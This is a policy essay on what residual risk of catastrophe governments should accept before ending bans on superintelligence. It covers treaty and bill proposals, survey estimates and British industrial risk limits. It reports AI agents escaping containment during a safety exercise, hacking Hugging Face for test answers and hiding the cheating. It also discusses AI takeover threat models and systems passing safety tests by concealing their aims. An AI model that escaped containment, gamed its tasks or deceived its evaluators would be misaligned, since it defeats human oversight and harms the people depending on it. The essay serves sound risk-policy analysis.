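# How Much Risk of Catastrophe to Accept Before Permitting Superintelligence

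## Bans on superintelligence and the question of when they may end

Superintelligence is AI that substantially outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, though many AI developers say they aim to. Since late 2025, scientists, campaigners and legislators have pressed governments to ban it, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills to do so in the United States and the United Kingdom. Many of the people behind these efforts would accept superintelligence if it were safe, but they have said much less about how large a chance of catastrophe would be acceptable when a government lets developers go ahead.

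In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and their concern starts with how developers make modern AI. An automated training process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well, and nobody can read a goal off those weights or set one by hand. Training therefore does not guarantee that a system will pursue what its makers intended. A system that plans far better than people and has a different aim could permanently take control from them. It might then cause human extinction deliberately, to stop humans from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing some unrelated aim. Scher and colleagues also expect that AI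 able to do AI research would speed up the development of its successors, perhaps carrying the technology well past human level within months or a few years.

Their evidence that nobody will solve this in time is indirect. They observe that users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and infer that the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence (getting it to pursue what people want) must be far from solved. The inference is reasonable but limited, because a model that users can trick is different from a model with hostile goals, and progress on one problem may not track progress on the other. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts a more relevant incident, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, while trying to conceal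 the cheating. The agents were seeking answers rather than power, but containment still failed.

People who build these systems share much of the worry. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Scher and colleagues collect these figures, which are subjective judgments about different events. Amodei's estimate, for example, includes catastrophes well short of extinction. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI safety researcher who supports the American bill, also sees a potential upside, saying that superintelligence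 "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong", according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

### Four terms for the risk

*Residual risk* is the probability of catastrophe that remains after all safety measures are in place. Catastrophe here means human extinction unless a passage defines it more broadly. Residual risk is never zero for any technology, so the question is always how much to tolerate.

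A *risk limit* is the highest residual risk at which a government may lift the ban on superintelligence. It needs to specify both an outcome and a unit. A 1% limit on the chance of extinction, for example, could apply to each year, to each system that anyone builds, or to the whole future, and a limit that sounds strict in one of these units may be very loose in another. At present each developer in effect chooses its own limit. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, the Texas congressman who co-wrote the American bill, objecting that voluntary commitments based on a company's own risk tolerance are "not how this works in any other industry".

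*Transition risk* is the one-time risk of catastrophe in moving from a world without superintelligence to a world with it. *Background risk*, such as the risk of nuclear war or a natural pandemic, continues every year whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. The two are easy to confuse because both are expressed as percentages. A transition risk of 1% is about as large as a background risk of 0.1% a year over ten years. Someone who thinks the background risk is high, and that superintelligence would lower it, can accept a larger transition risk than someone who thinks the world is already fairly safe.

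### What the proposals provide for their own end

The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, launched in October 2025. Tens of thousands of people have signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hardin (2026) reproduces the one-sentence text in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in.

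There is no number in that sentence and no body to judge when the world has met its terms. The conditions are also necessary ones only. A government that kept the ban after winning both consensus and buy-in would not be going against the text, since "not lifted before" rules out lifting too early and is silent about keeping a ban too long. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said that it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures, which is a fair reading of the intention. Still, the word "safely" hides the difficulty. A scientist asked whether a project will go safely has to know what chance of failure still counts as safe, so a risk limit comes back in through the consensus that was supposed to make it unnecessary. (What would count as consensus or buy-in is a problem of its own.)

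Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is much more detailed. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computation that anyone may use to train a model, track the world's AI chips, and restrict research that leads toward superintelligence. On when all this should stop, the paper has several formulas that do not quite agree. The abstract has the halt lasting until AI development can proceed "without these risks", which is, taken literally, a risk limit of zero. The main text has it lasting until conditions are "no longer catastrophically dangerous", which is looser. It then lists what lifting might require, as a matter still open to debate:

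- an alignment research field with a years-long record of solving its problems
- established agreement that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation
- a globally monitored development project that proceeds with "due caution"

Governments might add conditions about unemployment, geopolitical instability or the concentration of power.

The only number Scher and colleagues attach to the decision is a 10% chance of extinction, which they call "unacceptable". They compare it with the nuclear industry and other fields, where regulators insist on strict measures against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would cause millions of times fewer deaths. This comparison implies a limit well below 10%. Dividing by a few hundred gives a few hundredths of a percent, and accounting for the number of deaths would lower it further. Scher and colleagues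 do not do this calculation, and it would be rough because nuclear limits are usually yearly and the 10% is a total.

The draft articles are stricter than the discussion around them. Article I unconditionally forbids developing superintelligence, and only the preamble, which refers to preventing it "under present conditions", suggests that conditions might change. Article XV makes the treaty's duration unlimited. Article XIV requires a review conference every three years to assess whether the treaty is serving its purposes. Amendments take effect by consensus of the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. Other parties may recommend changes, but the Council need not adopt them. None of the articles on purpose, revision or duration contains a test of safety. Lifting the ban would require an amendment, which either the United States or China could block by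 withholding its agreement.

A technical body may also change the caps on computation and grant exemptions from them, subject to a veto by any Council member, so the restrictions could loosen in stages without anyone declaring the ban over. A state may withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its "supreme interests", but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still face sabotage or even military action if it then started toward superintelligence. An appendix sketches a hypothetical six-stage path, in which the fifth stage is solving the problems that stand in the way of superintelligence and the sixth is building it safely. Scher and colleagues plainly expect the ban to end, possibly decades from now, but they leave it to future governments to recognize when that time has come.

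The American bill sets no such condition for ending its ban on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Casar announced the bill on September 3, 2026 and unveiled it on September 23. The announcement from Sanders' Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a separate, temporary pause on advanced AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules. According to Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the pause would end once the new agency is running and has clear rules and procedures for reviewing models, but the summary gives no end condition for the ban. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone builds, and individuals who break the law would face up to twenty years in prison.

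The definition in a permanent ban matters a great deal, because systems that meet it are illegal forever, while other systems only have to wait for rules. The bill from Sanders and Casar would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The cognitive performance test sets a much lower bar than outperforming humans at essentially everything. The bill would also ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) includes the objection that AI already in use has these traits. If that is right, the permanent ban could cover systems that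 the bill's sponsors meant only to pause.

Sanders has written an end condition into a moratorium before. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in March, would stop new construction only until Congress enacts legislation that safeguards the public from the dangers of AI. The condition is odd because it depends on Congress passing a law rather than on anything being safe. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus turned against the superintelligence bill because it has no end condition. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) saw a case for a pause, even one lasting several years, until there are "much better ideas about regulation and alignment", but thought a permanent, unilateral ban went too far. Fortune reported that even one of the bill's supporters, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, endorsed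 a ban in more limited terms, as a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026 as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, and the text in its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* contains no clause for lifting the ban, no expiry date and no review of whether the ban should continue, so the ban would last until Parliament repealed it. The bill does require other reviews. Ministers must review their assessment of the required precautions at least every six months, and the register of companies that supply computing power at least every twelve. They must review their emergency plans once a year and rehearse them every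 six months. An emergency order against a particular developer lapses after six months at most, and a minister who wants to renew it must check that the grounds still hold and give Parliament the reasons. The drafters could clearly have given the ban a similar time limit and renewal test.

Proof of safety would not exempt a developer from the British ban either. The bill defines a superintelligence as a system that "can cause serious damage" to national security because it is able to neutralise or subvert the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. A perfectly obedient system with that ability would still fall under the definition. Neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary safety code is a defence. When a court decides whether a developer was reckless, extra precautions count in the developer's favour only if they were meant to prevent superintelligence,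 not to make it safer. The bill would also require ministers to seek a worldwide treaty, but its list of what the treaty should include does not mention how the treaty might end.

The bills do not match the arguments for them. Sobel told Parliament that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control. Sanders argued that companies should not press ahead while their own leaders admit to losing control. Both arguments rely on present ignorance, so they would weaken if someone learned how to control such a system, but the prohibitions would not change.

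### Lifting wrongly and waiting wrongly

A government that has banned superintelligence can make two mistakes. It can lift the ban while the residual risk is still above the limit, which may kill everyone. It can also keep the ban after the residual risk has fallen below the limit, and people then go without whatever superintelligence would have brought in the meantime. On optimistic accounts, that includes cures for diseases that kill people every day.

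Governments cannot observe the residual risk directly. They see only evidence about it, such as test results and the track record of earlier systems, so any rule for ending a ban trades the risk of permitting a dangerous system against the risk of blocking a safe one. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a government will permit a design for superintelligence only after it passes a safety test. A dangerous design passes 5% of the time and a safe design 90% of the time. Before testing, the design is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and a dangerous design, if built, kills everyone.

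One pass lowers the chance that the design is dangerous from 50% to about 5%. That is enough for a risk limit of 10%, but the government would reject a safe design 10% of the time. A limit of 1% requires two passes in a row, and a safe design would fail at least one of those tests 19% of the time. A limit of one in a billion requires eight passes in a row, and a safe design would fail at least one of them 57% of the time. A permanent ban is stricter still, since no evidence would be enough to end it.

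The calculation makes the strict rule look safer than it is, because it treats each pass as independent evidence. A system that passed the first test by hiding its aims would probably pass the next seven the same way. Repeating the test cannot reduce the remaining risk below the chance that the test misses the danger entirely, and nobody is likely to know that chance to one part in a billion. A better test, which dangerous designs pass less often and safe designs pass at least as often, reduces the risk of lifting the ban too early without raising the risk of keeping it too long. A ban that leaves time to develop such tests therefore has a benefit that a stricter cutoff does not.

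Scher and colleagues argue that a five-year pause might cut the risk substantially and still not be enough, so the treaty should allow for a very long one, which leaders can shorten if they later find it excessive. Their reasoning is roughly that waiting too long is the better error, since a government can correct it the following year but can never correct extinction. The argument has real force, though waiting is not fully reversible either, because ending an unnecessary delay cannot bring back the people who died during it.

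Waiting also risks catastrophe, because a ban may fail. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pact between the two countries without worldwide enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year, which makes a secret project easier to run over time unless the restrictions on research hold. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. A government in that position could reasonably accept a higher risk in lifting the ban than it would if the ban were secure.

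Suggested limits reflect very different views of this trade. At the strict end, Russell reasons from the limits engineers already accept for nuclear plants. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has given about 2% as his personal limit, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has calculated that people now alive could gain from accepting far larger risks. The figures in the rows below also use different units, so they cannot be placed on a single scale.

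| Suggested limit | Outcome and unit | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| About one in a billion | Extinction, per year | Limits on industrial accidents, tightened because everyone would die; Russell argues along these lines |
| About 2% | Existential catastrophe, once | Aaronson's own answer to how much risk the answers to humanity's greatest questions would be worth |
| Somewhere below 10% | Extinction, in total | Scher and colleagues reject 10% and name no lower figure |
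| Tens of percent | Death of everyone now alive, once | Bostrom's break-even calculation, which sets that risk against the deaths that superintelligence might prevent |

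## Which outcomes count as the catastrophe

The limits suggested so far cover different outcomes. Aaronson's 2% is for existential catastrophe, which usually includes some futures in which people survive. A government that accepted a 2% chance of extinction and ignored all other outcomes would be less strict than Aaronson, despite using the same number.

Public debate blurs which outcomes count by using a single figure, "p(doom)", for a person's probability that AI ends in disaster. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists several such estimates, including 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk and Amodei's estimate for a broader kind of catastrophe. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) introduces a similar list as estimates of human extinction, but a footnote defines p(doom) as the chance of "existentially catastrophic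 outcomes", which is broader. Anyone who compares a number from such a list with a limit on extinction risk may be comparing the probabilities of different events.

### Six candidates

Everyone who proposes a limit counts extinction, partly because of the number of deaths and partly because nobody would be left to correct the mistake. People who give weight to future generations also count the loss of those lives. Extinction is also the easiest of these outcomes to define, which matters in a law. But a limit on extinction alone would allow a plan that was almost certain to leave only a few thousand survivors, all in captivity.

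A permanent loss of human control can count as a catastrophe even if people survive it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, classes an outcome as existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. Under that definition, permanent loss of control belongs in the same category as extinction. Someone who mainly cares about deaths or living standards might leave it out, since people could live comfortably under AI systems they no longer control. Loss of control is also harder to recognise than extinction. People could lose control gradually, as many social institutions each come to depend less on human decisions, and there might be no date on which the catastrophe happened and no single system that caused it.

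A lasting dictatorship by whoever controls the AI is different because it requires an AI that obeys. Research that makes superintelligence more obedient could therefore lower the chance of extinction and raise the chance of dictatorship, and a government that counted only extinction would see only the benefit. Grey and Segerie count a totalitarian regime as existential if nobody could ever remove it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts placed the centralisation of power among the five most severe of 24 AI risks for 2025–2030. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and then revise their answers.

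Other forecasts concern ordinary authoritarian government. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would turn authoritarian by 2040 if AI progressed rapidly. Countries have escaped dictatorships before, so the argument for ranking this outcome as nearly as bad as extinction depends on AI blocking the usual ways of escape, for example by giving a ruler police and soldiers who never refuse an order.

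Vast, lasting suffering matters most to people who think some futures are worse than no future at all. Grey and Segerie describe futures with far more suffering than exists today, perhaps among trillions of artificial minds doing forced work or living inside simulations. People who doubt that software can suffer will put the chance of this near zero. Researchers can also easily omit this outcome by accident. Saeri and colleagues asked experts about risks to the welfare of AI systems, but none of the ten kinds of harm on their severity scale covered AI systems. The experts struggled to adapt the scale, and the researchers left that risk out of their main chart.

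A war or an engineered pandemic could happen during the transition even if the superintelligence were perfectly safe. A state might attack a rival's project before the rival finished it, or someone might use a less capable AI to design a pathogen. A company assessing its own model would probably leave out the war, because the model would not have started it. A government deciding whether to lift the ban has more reason to include the war, since it would follow from the government's decision. Forecasters disagree about where to draw the line between AI and non-AI catastrophes. Some of those surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine, while others thought the non-AI routes were substantial risks.

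For mass deaths short of extinction, the estimated risk depends heavily on the cutoff. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about two cutoffs. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. For a catastrophe caused by AI that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years, the median was 1% by 2050 if AI progressed slowly and 5% if it progressed rapidly.

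If the cutoff for what counts as a catastrophe is low, a risk limit is useless for deciding whether to permit superintelligence. Saeri and colleagues defined catastrophic harm as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to civilisation. Their experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level within five years if governments and companies carried on as they were, and put all 24 above 5% even with practical safeguards. By that definition, the risk already exceeds a 1% limit before anyone builds a superintelligence.

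*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) includes even more outcomes, such as severe harm through inequality, economic loss and unwelcome changes in social norms. This breadth makes sense for products that a regulator can correct or withdraw. But lifting a ban on superintelligence may be impossible to undo, so permanence is a better basis for the list than breadth. Permanence cannot be the only criterion, though, because it would be strange to ignore a billion deaths on the grounds that the survivors could rebuild.

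### Adding, separating and weighting

Suppose a government is considering a plan to lift the ban, and its advisers put the chance of extinction at 0.1%, of permanent loss of control at 0.4%, of lasting dictatorship at 1% and of a war that kills a billion people at 0.5%. The government's limit on total risk is 1%. If the limit covers only extinction, the plan passes. If it also covers loss of control, the risk is 0.5% and the plan still passes. If it covers all four outcomes, the risk is 2%, twice the limit, and the plan fails.

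The plan is the same in all these verdicts. The 2% sum assumes that the four outcomes never occur together, but a war might well end in a dictatorship. If the outcomes overlapped as much as possible, the chance of at least one would be 1%, the same as the chance of dictatorship alone. The true chance is therefore between 1% and 2%, and the plan fails unless the overlap is complete.

Instead of setting one limit on the sum of the chances, the government could set a limit for each outcome or multiply each chance by a weight for severity. The limits and weights below are invented to show how the same plan fares under each method.

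| Outcome | Chance | Running sum | Separate limit | Weight | Chance × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% (passes) | 1 | 0.10% |
| Permanent loss of control | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.5% (passes) | 0.5 | 0.20% |
| Lasting dictatorship | 1% | 1.5% | 0.5% (fails) | 0.3 | 0.30% |
| War killing a billion people | 0.5% | 2% | 1% (passes) | 0.125 | 0.06% |
| Verdict | | Fails at 2% | Fails on dictatorship | | Passes at 0.66% |

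Separate limits identify what to fix. Here the developers would need to change who controls the system, and further work on preventing extinction would not help them. But each added category of risk brings its own allowance, so a government that gave each of the 24 risks in the Delphi study a 1% limit could end up permitting a total of nearly 24%. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that AI developers' safety frameworks mostly judge risks one at a time and leave the total implicit. They consider it unsettled whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to reject a whole system.

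A limit on the sum allows trades that few people would want. Developers could cut the risk of war from 0.5% to 0.1% and let the risk of extinction rise from 0.1% to 0.5% without changing the sum. Established risk management sometimes permits such offsets under a principle that Ziosi and colleagues call "globally at least equivalent", which lets a reduction in one risk make up for an increase in another. The principle works when the harms are similar, but applying it to a sum that includes both extinction and war treats them as equally bad.

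Weights are meant to solve this. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for estimating and regulating AI risk, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm, so an outcome contributes more if it is more likely or worse. It sets a budget that limits how much risk each component of an AI system may contribute. The weights are hard to choose. In the table, war has a weight of 0.125 because a billion deaths is about an eighth of the world's population, but there is no similar calculation for dictatorship. The plan passes if dictatorship has a weight of 0.3 and fails if the weight is above about 0.64, so the verdict depends on whether a lasting dictatorship is more or less than about two-thirds as bad as everyone dying.

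Saeri and colleagues faced the same problem. Their scale put "authoritarian lock-in" at the same level as a million deaths, and they acknowledge that more than 100 million might be closer. In the example, the plan would pass either way, since 100 million deaths is only about 1% of the world's population. The risk of dictatorship can rule out the plan only if dictatorship counts as bad for reasons other than deaths. Weights can also exceed one. For someone who thinks vast suffering would be a hundred times worse than extinction, a 0.01% chance of it uses up the entire 1% limit.

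A weighted sum is no longer a probability, which makes it hard to explain to the public and easy to adjust until a favoured plan passes. A government could avoid some of this by limiting the risk of extinction to, say, 0.1% and the unweighted sum of all the risks, including extinction, to 1%. The strict limit would prevent a lower risk of war from making up for an extinction risk above 0.1%, and the looser one would prevent separate allowances for each outcome from adding up to a large total. The government would still have to decide which outcomes to include in the sum, but it could debate that in public, and nobody would have to say how many deaths are as bad as a dictatorship.

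### Risk added over a continued ban

The figures in the example are total risks. Marginal risk is the amount that lifting the ban adds to the risk that would exist if the ban stayed. Suppose that, with the ban in place over the same period, there would still be a 0.5% chance of the billion-death war and a 0.6% chance of a lasting dictatorship. Lifting the ban then adds nothing to the risk of war and 0.4 percentage points to the risk of dictatorship. With extinction and loss of control included, the marginal risk is 0.9%, so the plan is under a 1% limit that it exceeded when the government counted total risk.

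*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends measuring marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, as opposed to new dangers such as rogue AI. The increase should be in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also starts from the risk without AI, but notes that loss of control has no such baseline. Under a secure ban, there would also be no baseline risk of losing control to a superintelligence, so the total and marginal risks would be the same.

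If a ban is insecure and a secret project has a 0.4% chance of ending in loss of control, lifting the ban adds nothing to that risk in the example, and the marginal total falls to 0.5%. A government can therefore justify ending a ban more easily if it expects the ban to work badly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns of the same pattern among companies, each of which might behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. The estimate of the danger under a ban deserves as much scrutiny as the estimate of the danger without one, especially when a government that wants to go ahead makes both.

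Criticism of marginal risk in 2026 focused mostly on shifting baselines. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers compare new models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models or competitors' models. They describe a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which each step looks small while the absolute risk keeps rising. For example, if five successive systems each add 0.8 percentage points of risk, all five pass a 1% marginal limit, but together they add 4 percentage points. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also warns that comparing each model with earlier AI can lead to a "gradual normalization of intolerable risks".

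A government could answer most of this criticism by measuring every later system against the world as it was under the ban, rather than against the last system it approved. Marginal risk seems sound for this decision, since a danger that would be equally large under both options gives no reason to choose between them. Total risk is still worth reporting because estimating it doesn't require guessing how the ban would have gone.

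Forecasts give a rough idea of how large the added risk might be. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, first if AI remained a capable assistant and then if it matched or surpassed the best humans by 2030. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% in the slow case and 10% in the rapid one. The eight-point difference overstates the added risk if advanced AI would also prevent some wars and pandemics. In the rapid case, the median for a catastrophe of that size from any cause was 15%. The difference is also an imperfect measure because slow progress is not the same as a ban.

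### How the wording changes the estimate

A limit is only useful alongside an estimate of the risk, and estimates depend on the question asked. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers mentioned earlier, the organisers randomly assigned each researcher one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The median answer was 5% for the chance that future AI advances would cause this outcome, and also 5% when the question specified the next 100 years. In the version that named human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, the median was 10%.

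These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction and so cannot be likelier than all of them combined. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves, and some of the gap may come from people favouring round numbers. Still, a government with a 7% limit that relied on the median answer would have kept the ban based on one question and lifted it based on another.

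All the respondents also answered a question in which they divided 100% among long-run outcomes ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the extremely bad outcome was again 5%, but the mean was 9%, compared with 16% for the version about AI advances in general. The mean was lower even though the label was at least as broad, perhaps because respondents also had to assign probability to good outcomes.

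AI Impacts takes the similar medians as evidence that the result is robust. The medians support the claim that the typical researcher saw a serious risk, but they are less useful for deciding whether a plan meets a limit on extinction risk. The organisers say they cannot tell how much of the 5% was for literal extinction, and that some respondents' comments suggest the share was low.

The format of the answer can matter far more. In one experiment, college graduates estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. When the researchers asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they gave examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds of one in some number, the median was one in 15 million. Spread over the rest of the century, that is slightly under one in a billion a year, which would satisfy the strictest limit anyone has suggested. AI Impacts doubts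 that the effect carries over to AI researchers. It points out that only one study has found it, that someone who means 0.0001% has no reason to write 5%, and that respondents who had thought more about extinction gave similar or somewhat higher figures. Those are good reasons to trust the 5% more than the one in 15 million, but they don't make either figure precise enough to check against a very strict limit.

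A disagreement about risk can nearly vanish when the outcome and the period change. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of discussion between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. At the end, the median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among the worried participants and 0.12% among the sceptics. The organisers also asked about a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years, which included major falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. The medians were then 40% and 30%. A limit on the chance of existential catastrophe this century would split the two groups, while a limit on the wider set over a thousand years would lead both to reject almost any plan.

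Later surveys have reused the 2023 wording, though not with a comparable group of researchers. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models the general version word for word. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. The agreement is not good evidence about the risk, because the models had probably absorbed the published answers in training. In 18% of their explanations, they referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

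Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put the general version of the question to the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares, who is president of MIRI. They also told people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI causing extinction, so we can't tell how much of the gap from the researchers' 5% is due to the added instruction. But the instruction does make the question answerable, because people know which future to imagine. A government comparing an estimate with its risk limit would instead need people to assume that every planned safety measure is in place.

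## How regulators of nuclear power, aviation and industry limit risk

Regulators of nuclear power, aviation and heavy industry already permit activities that could kill many people, so they have had to decide how much risk is too much. The strictest limits suggested for superintelligence are based on theirs.

These regulators limit two kinds of risk. *Individual risk* is one person's yearly chance of dying from a hazard. *Societal risk* is the chance of an event that kills many people at once. A chemical plant beside a farmhouse may pose a high individual risk to the farmer but almost no societal risk, while a well-run plant beside a city may pose a low individual risk to each resident but a high societal risk.

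### Britain's three bands

Britain has the most explicit scheme. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. Layfield thought that public opinion should underlie such judgments, but that the public had too little information to form one. HSE published its response in 1988, noting that the word "tolerable" was new in discussions of industrial risk. A tolerable risk is one that people will put up with for the sake of a benefit, as long as someone keeps it under control and review.

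HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives the fullest account of the scheme and applies it to hazards of every kind. The figures are one person's chance of dying in a given year.

| Band | Workers | Members of the public | What HSE does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Rules the activity out whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons |
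| Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Requires the operator to keep reducing the risk until more would cost grossly more than it gains |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Usually asks for nothing further |

According to the consultancy Risktec, HSE set the limit for workers at 1 in 1,000 because high-risk groups in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing already faced roughly that risk. The limit for the public is ten times lower because other people impose the risk on them, though HSE acknowledges that the factor of ten is a judgment. HSE defends the one-in-a-million boundary by comparing it with a person's total chance of dying, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. A hazard at the boundary adds about a ten-thousandth of that, roughly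 as much as people accept from gas, electricity or air travel.

HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 the yearly death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) and about 1 in 21,000 in construction, so even dangerous industries were far inside the limit for workers. Public concern often matters more than the size of the risk. Gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in the late 1990s, a risk in the lowest band, yet HSE still cracked down on landlords who skipped safety checks. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licensing for adventure centres, although the historical risk of death was low, according to the consultation document.

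### Gross disproportion

Most hazards fall in the middle band, where operators must reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), with no fixed number at which they may stop. The rule goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed when part of a roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal ruled that an employer could refuse a safety measure only by showing that the money, time and trouble it required were grossly disproportionate to the risk it would avert.

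ALARP requires an operator to adopt a measure even when it costs somewhat more than it is worth, whereas an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend it only if it was worth more than it cost. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, while spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would obviously be proportionate.

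HSE has no formula for how far the cost of a safety measure must exceed its benefits before the measure is no longer required. Its nuclear inspectors start from rules of thumb that HSE gave the Sizewell B inquiry in 1987, which call for spending up to three times the benefits to reduce risks to workers, twice the benefits for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones.

The answer in the explosion example depends on how likely the explosion is, which the example leaves out. Suppose an explosion that would kill 150 people has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, the plant will run for thirty years, and a £1 million device would remove the danger entirely. The device would save 0.045 lives on average. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document for inspectors of major chemical sites, valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, which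 makes the benefit about £74,000. Even with the factor of ten, the operator would have to spend at most about £740,000, so it could refuse to buy the device.

ALARP therefore sets how much effort must go into reducing a risk, and the risk that remains depends on the cost of safety measures. A hazard that is cheap to control will end up far below the upper limit, while one that is expensive to control may stay close to it. HSE also needs the upper limit because cost-benefit reasoning alone would let a sufficiently profitable activity impose any level of risk.

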